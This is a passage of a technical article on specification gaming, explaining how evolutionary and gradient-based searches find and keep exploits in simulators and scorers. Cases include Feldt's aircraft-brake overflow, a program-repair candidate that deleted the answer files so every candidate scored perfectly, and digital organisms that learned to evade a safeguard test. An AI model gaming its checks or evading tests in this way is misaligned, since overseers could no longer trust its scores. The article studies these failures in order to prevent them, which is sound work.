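# Specification gaming by search against simulators: how it works and what it costs in compute

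## What does it mean for a search to game a simulator?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written without doing what its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the block, the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face. Many researchers call this reward hacking. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses that name and distinguishes it from collateral damage, such as when a robot crosses a room as intended but breaks a vase on the way. A cleaning robot that makes new messes and then cleans them up is reward hacking, because its score rises but the office gets no cleaner.

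A simulator is a program, hand-written or learned from data, that stands in for the real task and returns outcomes. For example, it might take a design for a walking robot and return where the robot ends up. Engineers search in simulators because trials on real hardware are slow and expensive and may wreck the robot or hurt someone nearby, while a physics program often runs much faster than real time. They usually intend to use the winning design in the real world.

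The search proposes a candidate, simulates it, scores the outcome, selects the candidates from which the next proposals will come, and repeats. Evolutionary algorithms model this loop on breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, divides it into replication (copy the data that describe a candidate), variation (alter the copy at random) and selection (keep what scores well). For a legged robot, a natural score is the distance it walks before it falls.

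The score is the number that the optimiser is designed to increase. Researchers call it fitness in evolutionary search and reward in reinforcement learning. True performance is how well a behaviour does the intended task, measured outside the scorer. An evaluation is one run of one candidate through the scorer. An exploit is a behaviour whose high score depends on a flaw in the simulator or the scorer. Because the optimiser selects candidates by score alone, it improves true performance only to the extent that the two are correlated.

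The simulator and scorer are often a black box that takes in a candidate and returns only a score. From the outside, a perfect score caused by a broken calculation is therefore indistinguishable from one earned by a perfect performance.

### The aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, tried to evolve the control program for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the braking pressure on the drums.

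*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for stopping aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. The system had to stop each aircraft near a target distance, and always before 335 metres of tape had run out. The force in the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration could not exceed 2.8 g, and the force on the hook had to stay within the aircraft's structural limit. Every 10 metres, the control program received the length of cable that had run out and the speed of the drum, and set the pressure for the next 10 metres. It did not receive the aircraft's mass.

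To stop from 100 metres per second within 335 metres, an aircraft needs an average deceleration of at least 100² / (2 × 335), or about 15 metres per second squared. This is about 1.5 g, and the limit is 2.8 g, so there is some margin, but not a generous one.

Feldt wrote a scorer and let an evolutionary search write the braking program. A simple mechanical model, advancing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, returned four values from each simulated landing: where the aircraft stopped, and the highest cable force, hook force and deceleration. Each breach of a limit added penalty points, so lower scores were better and a perfect program scored zero. The penalties also guided the search by distinguishing between failures. A program that let the aircraft run past 335 metres received 80% of the maximum overrun penalty, plus up to 20% more depending on the aircraft's speed at that point, so a near miss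 ranked above a program that had hardly braked. Feldt (1999) reports in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* that a run had 200 generations of 1,000 programs, with 25 test landings to score each program, for a total of as many as five million simulated landings.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Feldt co-authored, describes what went wrong. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs that braked aircraft nearly perfectly, even heavy bombers. This speed made him suspicious. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found a fault in how it calculated the force at the moment the hook catches the cable.

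The fault was an overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and some kinds of stored number roll over when they grow too large, as a car's mileage counter does. A 16-bit counter, for example, runs from 0 to 65,535, and adding one more brings it back to 0. Some of the evolved programs braked so violently that the force exceeded what the calculation could hold, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the cable or hook and no harm to the pilot, so the programs received no penalty. The anecdote describes the braking as efficient, so the simulated aircraft evidently still stopped, even though the force was recorded incorrectly.

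Feldt wanted a gentle stop, but he scored programs on the force the simulator recorded. In ordinary braking, the recorded force matches the applied force, so penalizing it favors gentler stops. Past the overflow point, the applied force keeps rising but the recorded force drops to zero, so a program that brakes far too hard ranks above one that brakes slightly too hard.

The program with the best score would be about the worst one to install, because the force on a real cable can't overflow. The brakes would apply as much force as they could. If the hook tore out or the cable snapped, the aircraft would go off the end at speed, and if everything held, the deceleration could kill the pilot.

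Feldt's later results indicate how much easier it was to exploit the overflow than to solve the braking task. With the fault in place, the same kind of search had appeared to succeed almost immediately. In the 1998 experiment, the average evolved program failed about 1,300 of 10,000 test landings and the best of 80 programs failed 392, which suggests that those programs could no longer exploit the overflow. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), concluded that the braking task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

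Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, so that several could run side by side and outvote any that failed. But they would all evolve against the same simulator, so an error in it could lead them all to make the same mistake, which voting would not correct. Feldt called the evaluation environment a single point of failure and said that it had to be free from errors. An error in the simulator could also make conclusions drawn from it wrong. In 1999 Feldt noted that none of 400 evolved programs had ever broken the cable limit and suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might do, but that suggestion depends on the simulator calculating the force correctly.

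### Five kinds of flaw

An overflow is one of several flaws a scorer can have, and it helps to sort them by where they occur. The examples come from Lehman and colleagues, except the one about a learned model, which comes from Lehman.

- Numerical error: the computer's calculation departs from the mathematics that it approximates. One simulator computed motion in short time steps by a simple method that works well for ordinary movement; swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the errors of the method added up to free propulsion. Feldt's overflow belongs here too.
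- Programming bug: the code does something that its programmer never meant. Evolved robots in a video game wiggled straight up vertical walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the game engine.
- Missing physical constraint: the model leaves out a limit that reality enforces. An evolved lens system met its formal specification with one lens more than 20 metres thick.
- Error of a learned model: a model fitted to data gives wrong answers on inputs unlike those data. Evolution can produce patterns that an image-recognising neural network misidentifies with high confidence.
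- A scorer that checks too little: the outcome is correct as far as the test goes, and the test does not go far enough. An evolved "repair" of a sorting program returned an empty list, which the tests counted as not out of order.

A simulator can have several of these flaws at once, and its builder may know about some of them. For instance, Feldt's model left out the inertia of the hydraulics, so a simulated brake could change pressure faster than a real one. He documented that omission, but nobody had documented the overflow.

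### Faulty simulator or badly chosen objective?

In some cases the simulator is right and the objective is wrong. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in the early 1990s, encountered both this problem and its opposite. When he rewarded average speed over the ground, hoping for creatures that walked, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also move fast as it fell, so the physics was sound, but average speed was a poor measure of walking. When he rewarded swimming, he got the twitching creatures in the list above, which would have gone nowhere in real water. Speed through water was a reasonable objective, but the simulator mismeasured it.

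To tell whether the flaw is in the objective or the simulator, we can ask how the behaviour would score in the real world under the same rule. The flaw is in the objective if the score would stay high, and in the simulator if it would collapse.

The test classifies Feldt's case as gaming the simulator and the Lego case as gaming the objective, but many other cases are hard to classify. In one collaboration between computer scientists and physicists, a search evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the scorer. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the computer scientists asked why the physics model had allowed it. Lehman and colleagues file the episode under badly specified objectives, although they also describe it as an edge case in the simulator.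 Both descriptions are fair, because the energy model was both the simulator and the objective.

A fault in either the simulator or the score can be repaired by changing the other. Sims kept his speed measure but changed the start of each simulation so that tall creatures had time to topple before scoring began. Feldt could have corrected the overflow in his simulator, or he could have left it in place and penalised any program that set an extreme pressure.

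Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification. They regard a simulator bug as one instance of a broader failure of abstraction, in which the designer assumed something false about the world, probably without noticing. That seems the right view of the cause. Distinguishing simulator bugs from flawed rewards is still useful in practice, because a better physics engine would have stopped the twitching swimmers but had no effect on the towers.

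Both versions of the border still depend on intent. If researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can raise the score of an Atari game, exploiting a loophole in the game is a legitimate way to do it. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They concede that there is no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

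### What the optimiser needs from the scorer

Optimisers differ in how much they need from the scorer, and this determines which simulators they can run against.

Search methods need only a score for each candidate. Examples include random sampling, evolutionary algorithms and tree search. Evolution strategies are another example, which add random noise to a candidate's parameters and move towards the variants that scored well. Feldt's candidates were small programs built from arithmetic operations. His search ran each changed program and measured the total penalty, without having to calculate in advance how a slight change would alter it.

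Gradient-based methods work on candidates with adjustable numerical parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. They use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus systematically, to compute how a small change in each parameter would change some quantity of interest. In one important family of these methods, backpropagation does not extend into the simulator.

That family is policy-gradient reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s; write it π(a|s), with parameters θ. The probability of a whole simulated run is a long product, in which the policy's probabilities for the actions alternate with the simulator's probabilities for what happens next. The logarithm of the product is a sum. Differentiate the sum with respect to θ, and every simulator term vanishes, because θ does not appear in it. What remains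 is

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(a|s) ]

where J is the expected score, R is the total score of a run, the sum covers the steps of the run, and E is the average over many runs. The method backpropagates through the policy, which the programmer owns, and takes only the number R from the scorer. In effect it makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The simulator can remain a black box.

For a search to calculate gradients through the simulator, the simulator has to be differentiable, meaning that it returns both the next state and the derivatives of that state with respect to the previous state and the action. The search can then apply the chain rule from the score back through every simulated step to the policy.

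A search can use no gradient, a gradient through the policy only, or a gradient through both the policy and the simulator. Feldt's overflow shows how these cases can differ. An evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, keeps an overflowing program once it finds one. If a policy-gradient learner happened to sample pressures that triggered the overflow, it would receive an excellent score and make those pressures more likely, so it could learn the same exploit in much the same way. An optimiser that also uses the simulator's gradient would be steered away from the overflow. Just short of it, harder braking increases the recorded force and the penalty, so the gradient points towards gentler braking and gives no sign of the sudden drop in recorded force beyond. This protection applies only to flaws that begin abruptly. Where an error grows smoothly, as a twitching swimmer's free propulsion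 might grow with the speed of the twitch, the gradient can lead straight to it.

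## How does a search method find a flaw and keep it?

To exploit a flaw, a search has to generate a candidate that triggers it, then keep that candidate, or stay close to it, when drawing the next batch. The first step is mostly chance, but the second depends on the algorithm, so two algorithms that use the same simulator and the same amount of randomness can produce different solutions.

### Independent tries

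Best-of-n sampling is the simplest search method. It draws n candidates independently, scores each one, and returns the highest scorer. It doesn't use the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones.

Suppose a fraction p of candidates hits the flaw. One candidate misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent candidates all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To bring this down to 5%, n has to be about (ln 20)/p, or roughly 3/p. A 95% chance of finding the flaw therefore takes about 3,000 tries if one candidate in a thousand hits it, and about three million if one in a million does.

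If one candidate in a thousand exploits the flaw, 100 tries have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate however rare it is, so one exploit is enough if it outscores every legitimate candidate. Raising n improves the best legitimate candidate, but it also makes the search more likely to return an exploit.

This arithmetic may explain why Feldt's search exploited the overflow so quickly. Feldt later used populations of 1,000 programs. If three in every thousand random programs brake hard enough to overflow the calculation, a first generation of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

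### When partial exploits already score

Iterated search can need far fewer tries than 3/p if a partial exploit scores higher than no exploit. For example, if an exploit requires 20 on/off switches to be set correctly, a random setting gets all 20 right about once in a million tries, so independent sampling needs about 3.1 million tries for a 95% chance of finding it.

Now suppose that each correct switch adds a little to the score. A search can flip one switch at random, keep the change if the score rises, and undo it if the score falls. Even if all 20 switches start in the wrong position, the search only has to pick each one once, so it has a 95% chance of completing the exploit within about 120 flips.

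The twitching swimmers from Sims's simulator would fit this pattern if a slightly faster twitch gave slightly more free propulsion. Feldt's overflow doesn't fit it, because the penalty kept rising up to the overflow point, so some program had to reach that point in a single jump.

### Genetic algorithms keep whole candidates

A genetic algorithm builds each generation from the best candidates of the last one. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately simple version to evolve neural networks with more than four million parameters. It scores N networks and takes the T highest scorers as parents. To make a child, it picks one of these parents at random and adds noise to every parameter:

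θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ is the parent's list of parameters, ε is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The algorithm makes N − 1 children this way and fills the last place with an exact copy of the previous generation's best network, a rule called elitism. Many genetic algorithms also combine parameters from two parents, but Such and colleagues left this out for simplicity.

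Under elitism, an exploit stays in the population until something else outscores it. Scores are often noisy, though, so the top scorer may just have been lucky. Such and colleagues therefore ran each of the top ten networks on 30 more episodes and copied the one with the highest mean score. Retesting removes flukes, including exploits that depend on an unusual starting position, but not exploits that work every time. It will also rank a reliable exploit above an intended behaviour that sometimes fails.

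An exploit can also spread. Each parent has about N/T children. If a fraction q of an exploiting parent's children still exploit the flaw, the exploit spreads when qN/T is above 1. With 1,000 candidates and 20 parents, each parent has about 50 children, so q must be above 2%. At q = 4%, the number of exploiting candidates roughly doubles each generation, and they fill all 20 parent places in about five generations. Below 2%, the exploit would tend to die out if the algorithm kept only mutated children, but elitism preserves one copy, which is enough if the researcher takes the top scorer as the result.

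### The canonical evolution strategy

*CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018) describes an evolution strategy as a kind of evolutionary algorithm that retains one individual per generation, the centre of the distribution from which it draws the next candidates. The strategy doesn't pass on whole candidates.

The canonical version dates from the 1970s. Its usual name is the (μ,λ) evolution strategy, where λ is the number of candidates that it samples and μ is the number that it selects. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, ran it on Atari games with λ = 798 and μ = 50. In each generation, the algorithm adds noise to the centre θ to make λ candidates, scores them, sorts them, and moves the centre to a weighted mean of the best μ:

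θ_new = θ + σ Σ wᵢεᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i

The sum runs over the selected candidates, from the best (i = 1) to the worst (i = μ), and the weights add up to one. With μ = 50, the best candidate has about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth has about 0.02%. The other 748 candidates have no influence.

If only one of 798 candidates exploits a flaw, the algorithm moves the centre about 8% of the way towards that candidate and then discards the candidate. The exploit lasts only if candidates in later generations keep finding the flaw.

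### The OpenAI-style evolution strategy

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version at OpenAI that discards nobody. It samples n noise vectors εᵢ, runs the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ to get a score Fᵢ for each, and updates the centre by

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each noise vector pulls the centre in its own direction, in proportion to its score. The algorithm passes on only the new centre, and σ stays fixed.

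This update follows the slope of an average. Write J(θ) for the mean score of candidates drawn around θ:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

To find how J changes with θ, we can use the same device as in the policy-gradient formula and differentiate the logarithm of the probability of each sample. For a bell curve centred on θ, that derivative is ε/σ. So

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

and the update estimates this expectation from n samples. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original score. A sharp cliff in F becomes a smooth slope in J, and a narrow spike in F becomes a low, wide bump.

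To reduce random error, the algorithm evaluates noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε. If both members of a pair get the same score, their contributions to the update cancel exactly, so the centre does not drift where all scores are equal.

### CMA-ES adapts its noise

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adjusts the size and shape of its cloud as it goes. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling rule

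xₖ = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

where m is the centre, σ is the overall step size and N(0, C) is a random vector whose spread depends on the matrix C. This matrix determines how widely to vary each parameter and which parameters to vary together. The default λ is small: 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, for n parameters, which comes to 17 candidates for 100 parameters.

The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves m to a weighted mean of the better half. It then stretches C along the directions of recent successful steps, so the next batch reaches further that way. Finally, it adjusts the step size:

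σ_new = σ · exp[(c/d) · (‖p‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

Here p is a running sum of the centre's recent steps, corrected for the shape of C. The expression E‖N(0, I)‖ is the average length p would have if selection were random, and the constants c and d control the speed of adjustment. When recent steps point the same way, p is long and σ grows, and when they cancel out, p is short and σ shrinks.

From one generation to the next, CMA-ES keeps the mean m, the step size σ, the covariance matrix C and a record of its recent path, but no individual candidate. It can widen its sampling distribution to search a large region, then narrow it to search a small one. This helps less with large networks. Chrabaszcz and colleagues initially included step-size adaptation in their Atari runs, but with 1.7 million parameters and at most a few thousand updates, σ hardly changed, so they removed the adaptation.

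### A narrow flaw on a line

An example shows how these rules differ. Candidates are points on a line. A broad region of legitimate solutions scores 1. Elsewhere on the line, a flaw of width 0.01 scores 10, and the points around it score 0. The noise has standard deviation 0.1.

If the cloud is centred on the flaw, a candidate hits it when its noise is within 0.005 of zero. This happens about 4% of the time, so the average score is about 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. In the middle of the honest region, nearly every candidate scores 1, so the average is about 1. A method that maximises the average score therefore does better in the honest region, but a method that keeps its single best candidate will keep any that hits the flaw, because it scores 10 instead of 1.

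The average favours the flaw only if the flaw scores above about 25, since 4% of 25 is 1. It also favours the flaw if the noise is small enough:

| Standard deviation of noise | Share of candidates that hit, from the centre of the flaw | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 9.9 |

When the search's sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, the flaw and the region of intended solutions have the same average score. CMA-ES can cross this threshold during a run by shrinking its step size, but a strategy with fixed noise can't.

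The OpenAI-style strategy increases the average from its starting point, so a better average elsewhere helps only if the samples reach it. In this example, the average has a small peak around the flaw. If the honest region begins within about 0.18 of the flaw, that peak disappears and the strategy moves into the honest region. If the honest region is further away, a cloud of samples that starts around the flaw can stay there, with an average of 0.4.

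The canonical strategy falls between the two extremes because it keeps no single best candidate but ignores 94% of the population, including most of the zeros that would bring down the average. When the cloud is centred on the flaw, about 32 of the 798 candidates land on it. They fill 32 of the 50 selected places and carry about 92% of the weight, so the cloud stays around the flaw even when some other candidates land in the honest region.

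The chance of finding the flaw falls steeply with distance. From 0.2 away, or two standard deviations, about one sample in 185 hits the flaw, so about 555 samples give a 95% chance of finding it. From 0.5 away, about one sample in 6.7 million hits it.

Extra dimensions have a similar effect. If an exploit requires five independent parameters each to fall in a window that noise hits 4% of the time, the chance of hitting all five is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million, even with the cloud already centred on the flaw. To beat an average of 1 from legitimate solutions, the exploit would have to score about ten million. An elitist genetic algorithm would still keep this exploit if it found it.

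Researchers can also undo the effect of averaging if they run a strategy that maximises the average score but save the highest-scoring candidate it ever evaluated as the final result.

### Does the narrow-flaw example hold in large networks?

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used maps with two parameters to compare the OpenAI-style evolution strategy with a method that estimates the local slope from tiny changes to each parameter. On one map, the score rises along a path that gets steadily narrower. With wide noise, the evolution strategy stopped partway because too many of its candidates fell off the sides, while the slope-estimating method reached the end. An exploit that requires increasingly precise settings would have this shape.

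Another map has a series of small peaks on the way to the best region. The evolution strategy with wide noise passed over them, while the method that follows the slope got stuck on the first one. Narrow flaws that score only slightly higher than their surroundings would resemble these peaks.

A third map has a ring of high scores around a hole that scores zero. With wide noise, the strategy put its centre in the hole because the average score over the cloud of samples was highest there. The strategy passes on its centre as the final candidate, so a high average doesn't guarantee that the candidate itself scores well.

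Two-parameter maps may be a poor guide to networks with many thousands of parameters. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) argues that the contrast between evolution strategies and finite differences fades as the number of parameters grows. In n dimensions, the length of a random noise vector is almost always close to σ√n, so the samples are all about the same distance from the centre. This makes the evolution strategy's update proportional to a finite-difference estimate from the same samples, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

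This is a real objection to treating the two methods as fundamentally different. However, the proof concerns a finite-difference method that uses noise of the same size, whereas the slope-follower on the maps made tiny changes. Raisbeck and colleagues note that the shared estimate matches the true slope at the centre only if σ is small. In a network with 167,000 parameters and σ = 0.02, the size that Lehman, Chen and colleagues used for a simulated walking robot, each parameter moves by about 0.02 but the whole vector moves by about 8. Whether averaging rules out an exploit depends on whether the exploit still works after a random move of that length. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine this, because many of them may not affect the exploit.

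### What ranking does to an enormous score

In the OpenAI-style formula, each candidate's weight in the update is proportional to its score. If 999 candidates score about 1 and one finds an overflow that scores a million, that candidate determines nearly the whole update. Salimans and colleagues therefore replace the scores with ranks before each update. The exploit still ranks first, but it gets the same weight as it would with a score of 1.1.

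Suppose the ranks of 1,000 candidates are spaced evenly from −½ to ½. The top candidate contributes ½ times its noise vector. If the other 999 contributions point in random directions, they add up to a vector about 18 times as long, so one lucky hit has little effect on the direction of the step.

Rescaling the scores gives much weaker protection. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with populations of 30 and converted each score to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 30 candidates has an enormous score and the rest are equal, its z-score is √29, or about 5.4, however large the original score was. This limits the length of the step, but the other 29 contributions have a combined length of only about 1, so the step still points mostly toward the exploit.

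Replacing scores with ranks limits the influence of a rare, huge score in a method that uses the whole population. It doesn't help once the exploit is common, because if 40% of candidates exploit the flaw, they take the top 40% of the ranks and all move the search towards it. Ranking also changes nothing in best-of-n sampling or a genetic algorithm that selects the top T, because these methods already use only the order of the scores. The canonical strategy and CMA-ES also use only the order, and they give the most weight to the top candidates.

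Ranking can strengthen a weak exploit. If candidates that don't use a flaw all score 1.000 and those that do score 1.001, the raw scores barely differ, but ranking puts every exploiting candidate at the top. In the example on the line, the threshold of 25 no longer applies with ranking, because a flaw that scores 10 and one that scores 10 billion produce the same ranks.

### Noise in parameters and noise in actions

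Evolution strategies and policy-gradient methods both try random variations. An evolution strategy randomly changes the policy's parameters once, then runs the changed policy for the whole episode. A policy-gradient method keeps the parameters fixed during the episode and samples an action at each step from the policy's probabilities.

Some exploits are much easier to find by adding noise to a policy's parameters than to its actions. Suppose an exploit requires the same odd action at each of 100 steps, and the policy takes that action 10% of the time. Independent action noise produces the whole sequence with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A single change to the parameters, however, can make that action the most likely one at every step. If one random change in a thousand does this, trying 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one. Physics exploits that depend on a sustained rhythm, such as a continuous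 twitch, are probably also easier to find with parameter noise.

The reverse holds for an exploit that needs one odd action in one particular situation. If the policy takes that action 1% of the time, it has a 95% chance of taking it at least once in about 300 visits to the situation. Parameter noise might never produce the action without also changing what the policy does everywhere else. Salimans and colleagues met a version of this problem on Atari games, where randomly changed networks often took the same action whatever was on the screen. They had to make the network respond more strongly to small differences in the image.

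Parameter noise also makes it easier to give credit for delayed rewards. In the policy-gradient formula, the score multiplies a sum with one term per step, so the random error in the estimate (its variance) grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode. The corresponding term in an evolution strategy doesn't depend on the number of steps. Policy-gradient methods often reduce this error by discounting later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps after an action counts for about 0.004% of its value, so an exploit whose reward comes that late has almost no effect on training.

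Policy-gradient methods also maximise an average, taken over random actions. An exploit that fails if a single action is wrong scores poorly on that average at first, but training can make the required actions more and more probable until errors are rare. Policy-gradient methods are therefore more like CMA-ES, which can reduce its own noise, than like an evolution strategy with fixed σ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that optimising a whole distribution of solutions makes reward hacking harder. The arithmetic on the line supports this for narrow flaws, as long as the noise stays wide.

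### Flat ground and smooth slopes

A plain gradient method that differentiates the score can't find the flaw on the line at all unless it starts there. Its update is

θ_new = θ + α · F′(θ)

where F′ is the slope of the score. The ground around the flaw scores 0 everywhere, so F′ is 0 and θ never changes. It makes no difference whether the flaw scores 10 or ten billion. An estimate from tiny changes fails for the same reason, unless one of those changes happens to cross the edge of the flaw.

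The blurred score does slope there. At 0.2 from the flaw, with noise of 0.1, J rises by about 1.1 per unit of distance towards the flaw. A population of 798 gets about four hits from that position, and the search can use them to tell which way to move. At 0.5 away, the slope has almost vanished, so the score is effectively flat for the strategy too. Hansen recommends that CMA-ES users stop and reconsider the objective when scores are flat.

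Lehman, Chen and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with a slope-follower on a map where a gap of zero score separated two high regions. The evolution strategy, using wide noise, crossed the gap, while the slope-follower stopped at its edge. Adding momentum, which carries a search onward in its recent direction, got the slope-follower across. On a second map, with no high region on the far side, momentum carried the slope-follower into the zero region, but the evolution strategy stayed where it was because none of its samples scored higher.

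Policy-gradient methods don't differentiate the simulator, so a flat score doesn't stop them if some sampled run hits the flaw. But if every sampled run scores zero, the update is zero, so they depend on lucky samples to find an isolated flaw, as search does.

When the error grows smoothly, a differentiable simulator lets a search method follow the gradient to the flaw. Suppose that five parameters have to reach particular values, and that the score is 10 minus the squared distance from those values. If x is the list of the five parameters' offsets from their targets, the gradient is −2x, which points straight at the exploit. A step with learning rate ½ takes x to x − x = 0, so the method reaches the exploit in one step from any starting point. For the isolated five-parameter flaw, random noise succeeds once in ten million tries, even when the samples are already centered in the right place.

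Real simulators are rarely this simple. But if the propulsion the swimmers gained from the flaw grew smoothly with the speed of the twitch, a differentiable version of their simulator would compute its slope for every joint at once, and each update would make the twitch faster.

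## What have searches exploited in hand-written simulators and games?

Exploits in hand-written simulators are the easiest to explain, because researchers can read the code and look for the line at fault. Most of the well-known cases come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for stories on the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32. The researchers behind each published story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Lehman and colleagues call the result fact-checked. This procedure guards against exaggeration through retelling, but first-hand testimony is weaker evidence than replication.

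### Free energy from long time steps

Errors in Euler's method propelled Karl Sims's twitching swimmers. This simple method treats speed and force as constant until the next time step.

A weight on a spring shows where such energy can come from. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity, ω its frequency in radians per second and h the length of a time step. Euler's method computes

x_new = x + hv

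v_new = v − hω²x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values gives

v_new² + ω²x_new² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

A real spring keeps its energy or loses some to friction, but this one gains a fraction h²ω² of its energy at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once per second gains about 48% more energy per swing, and the energy of one that swings ten times per second grows about 28-fold per swing. Sims's creatures had powered joints and moved through simulated water, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but they suggest why a search that rewards speed would favour the fast twitches that the simulator modelled least accurately.

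Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If two of a creature's body parts touched at the corners in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. After Sims fixed these problems, the search produced many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Longer steps made the physics less accurate, so a robot's body determined how accurately it was simulated, and the search settled on bodies with only a few cells.

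During a long time step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which added energy, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. If the push grows in proportion to depth, as a compressed spring's does, the energy grows with the square of the depth. A cell can sink ten times as far in a step ten times as long, so it could receive up to 100 times as much energy.

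Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted how the time step was calculated.

### Crashed opponents and deleted answers

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. It computed the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so it could easily play on squares very far away. With such a function, an input of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million.

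The search found that opening with a very distant move won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include each new move, and a distant enough move made them run out of memory and crash, which forfeited the game. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 squares takes 100 million bytes at one byte per square, more memory than most personal computers had at the time.

The flaw was in the opposing programs, not the rules of the game. These programs were part of the scorer because the score depended on beating them. A program that stored only the occupied squares could have handled the distant move, so the network would have had to beat it at tic-tac-toe.

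In another case, an evolutionary algorithm for repairing faulty programs scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when they were missing.

The deletion changed the scorer for every candidate, so even candidates that had inherited nothing from the one that made the deletion got perfect scores. From then on, selection could no longer favor good repairs over bad ones.

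### One patch after another

After one flaw is fixed, the next search may exploit another instead of doing the task. In the carbon project, the physicists patched their energy model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The search then found a low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. They had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

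A search can defeat a test that researchers add as a safeguard, as happened in Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. In one experiment, he tried to keep them from evolving faster replication by measuring every mutant in a separate test environment and eliminating any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

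The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria replaced these inputs with random ones like those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

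A suspiciously good result can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several input signals to pass on. The winning solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested every possible case, and the solution got all of them right. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, which made some explicit conditions unnecessary. The team could test every case because the multiplexer has a limited number of inputs, whereas Feldt couldn't have tested every possible aircraft landing.

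### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing them all completes the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play the Atari version with the canonical evolution strategy, and one run exploited a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed for decades.

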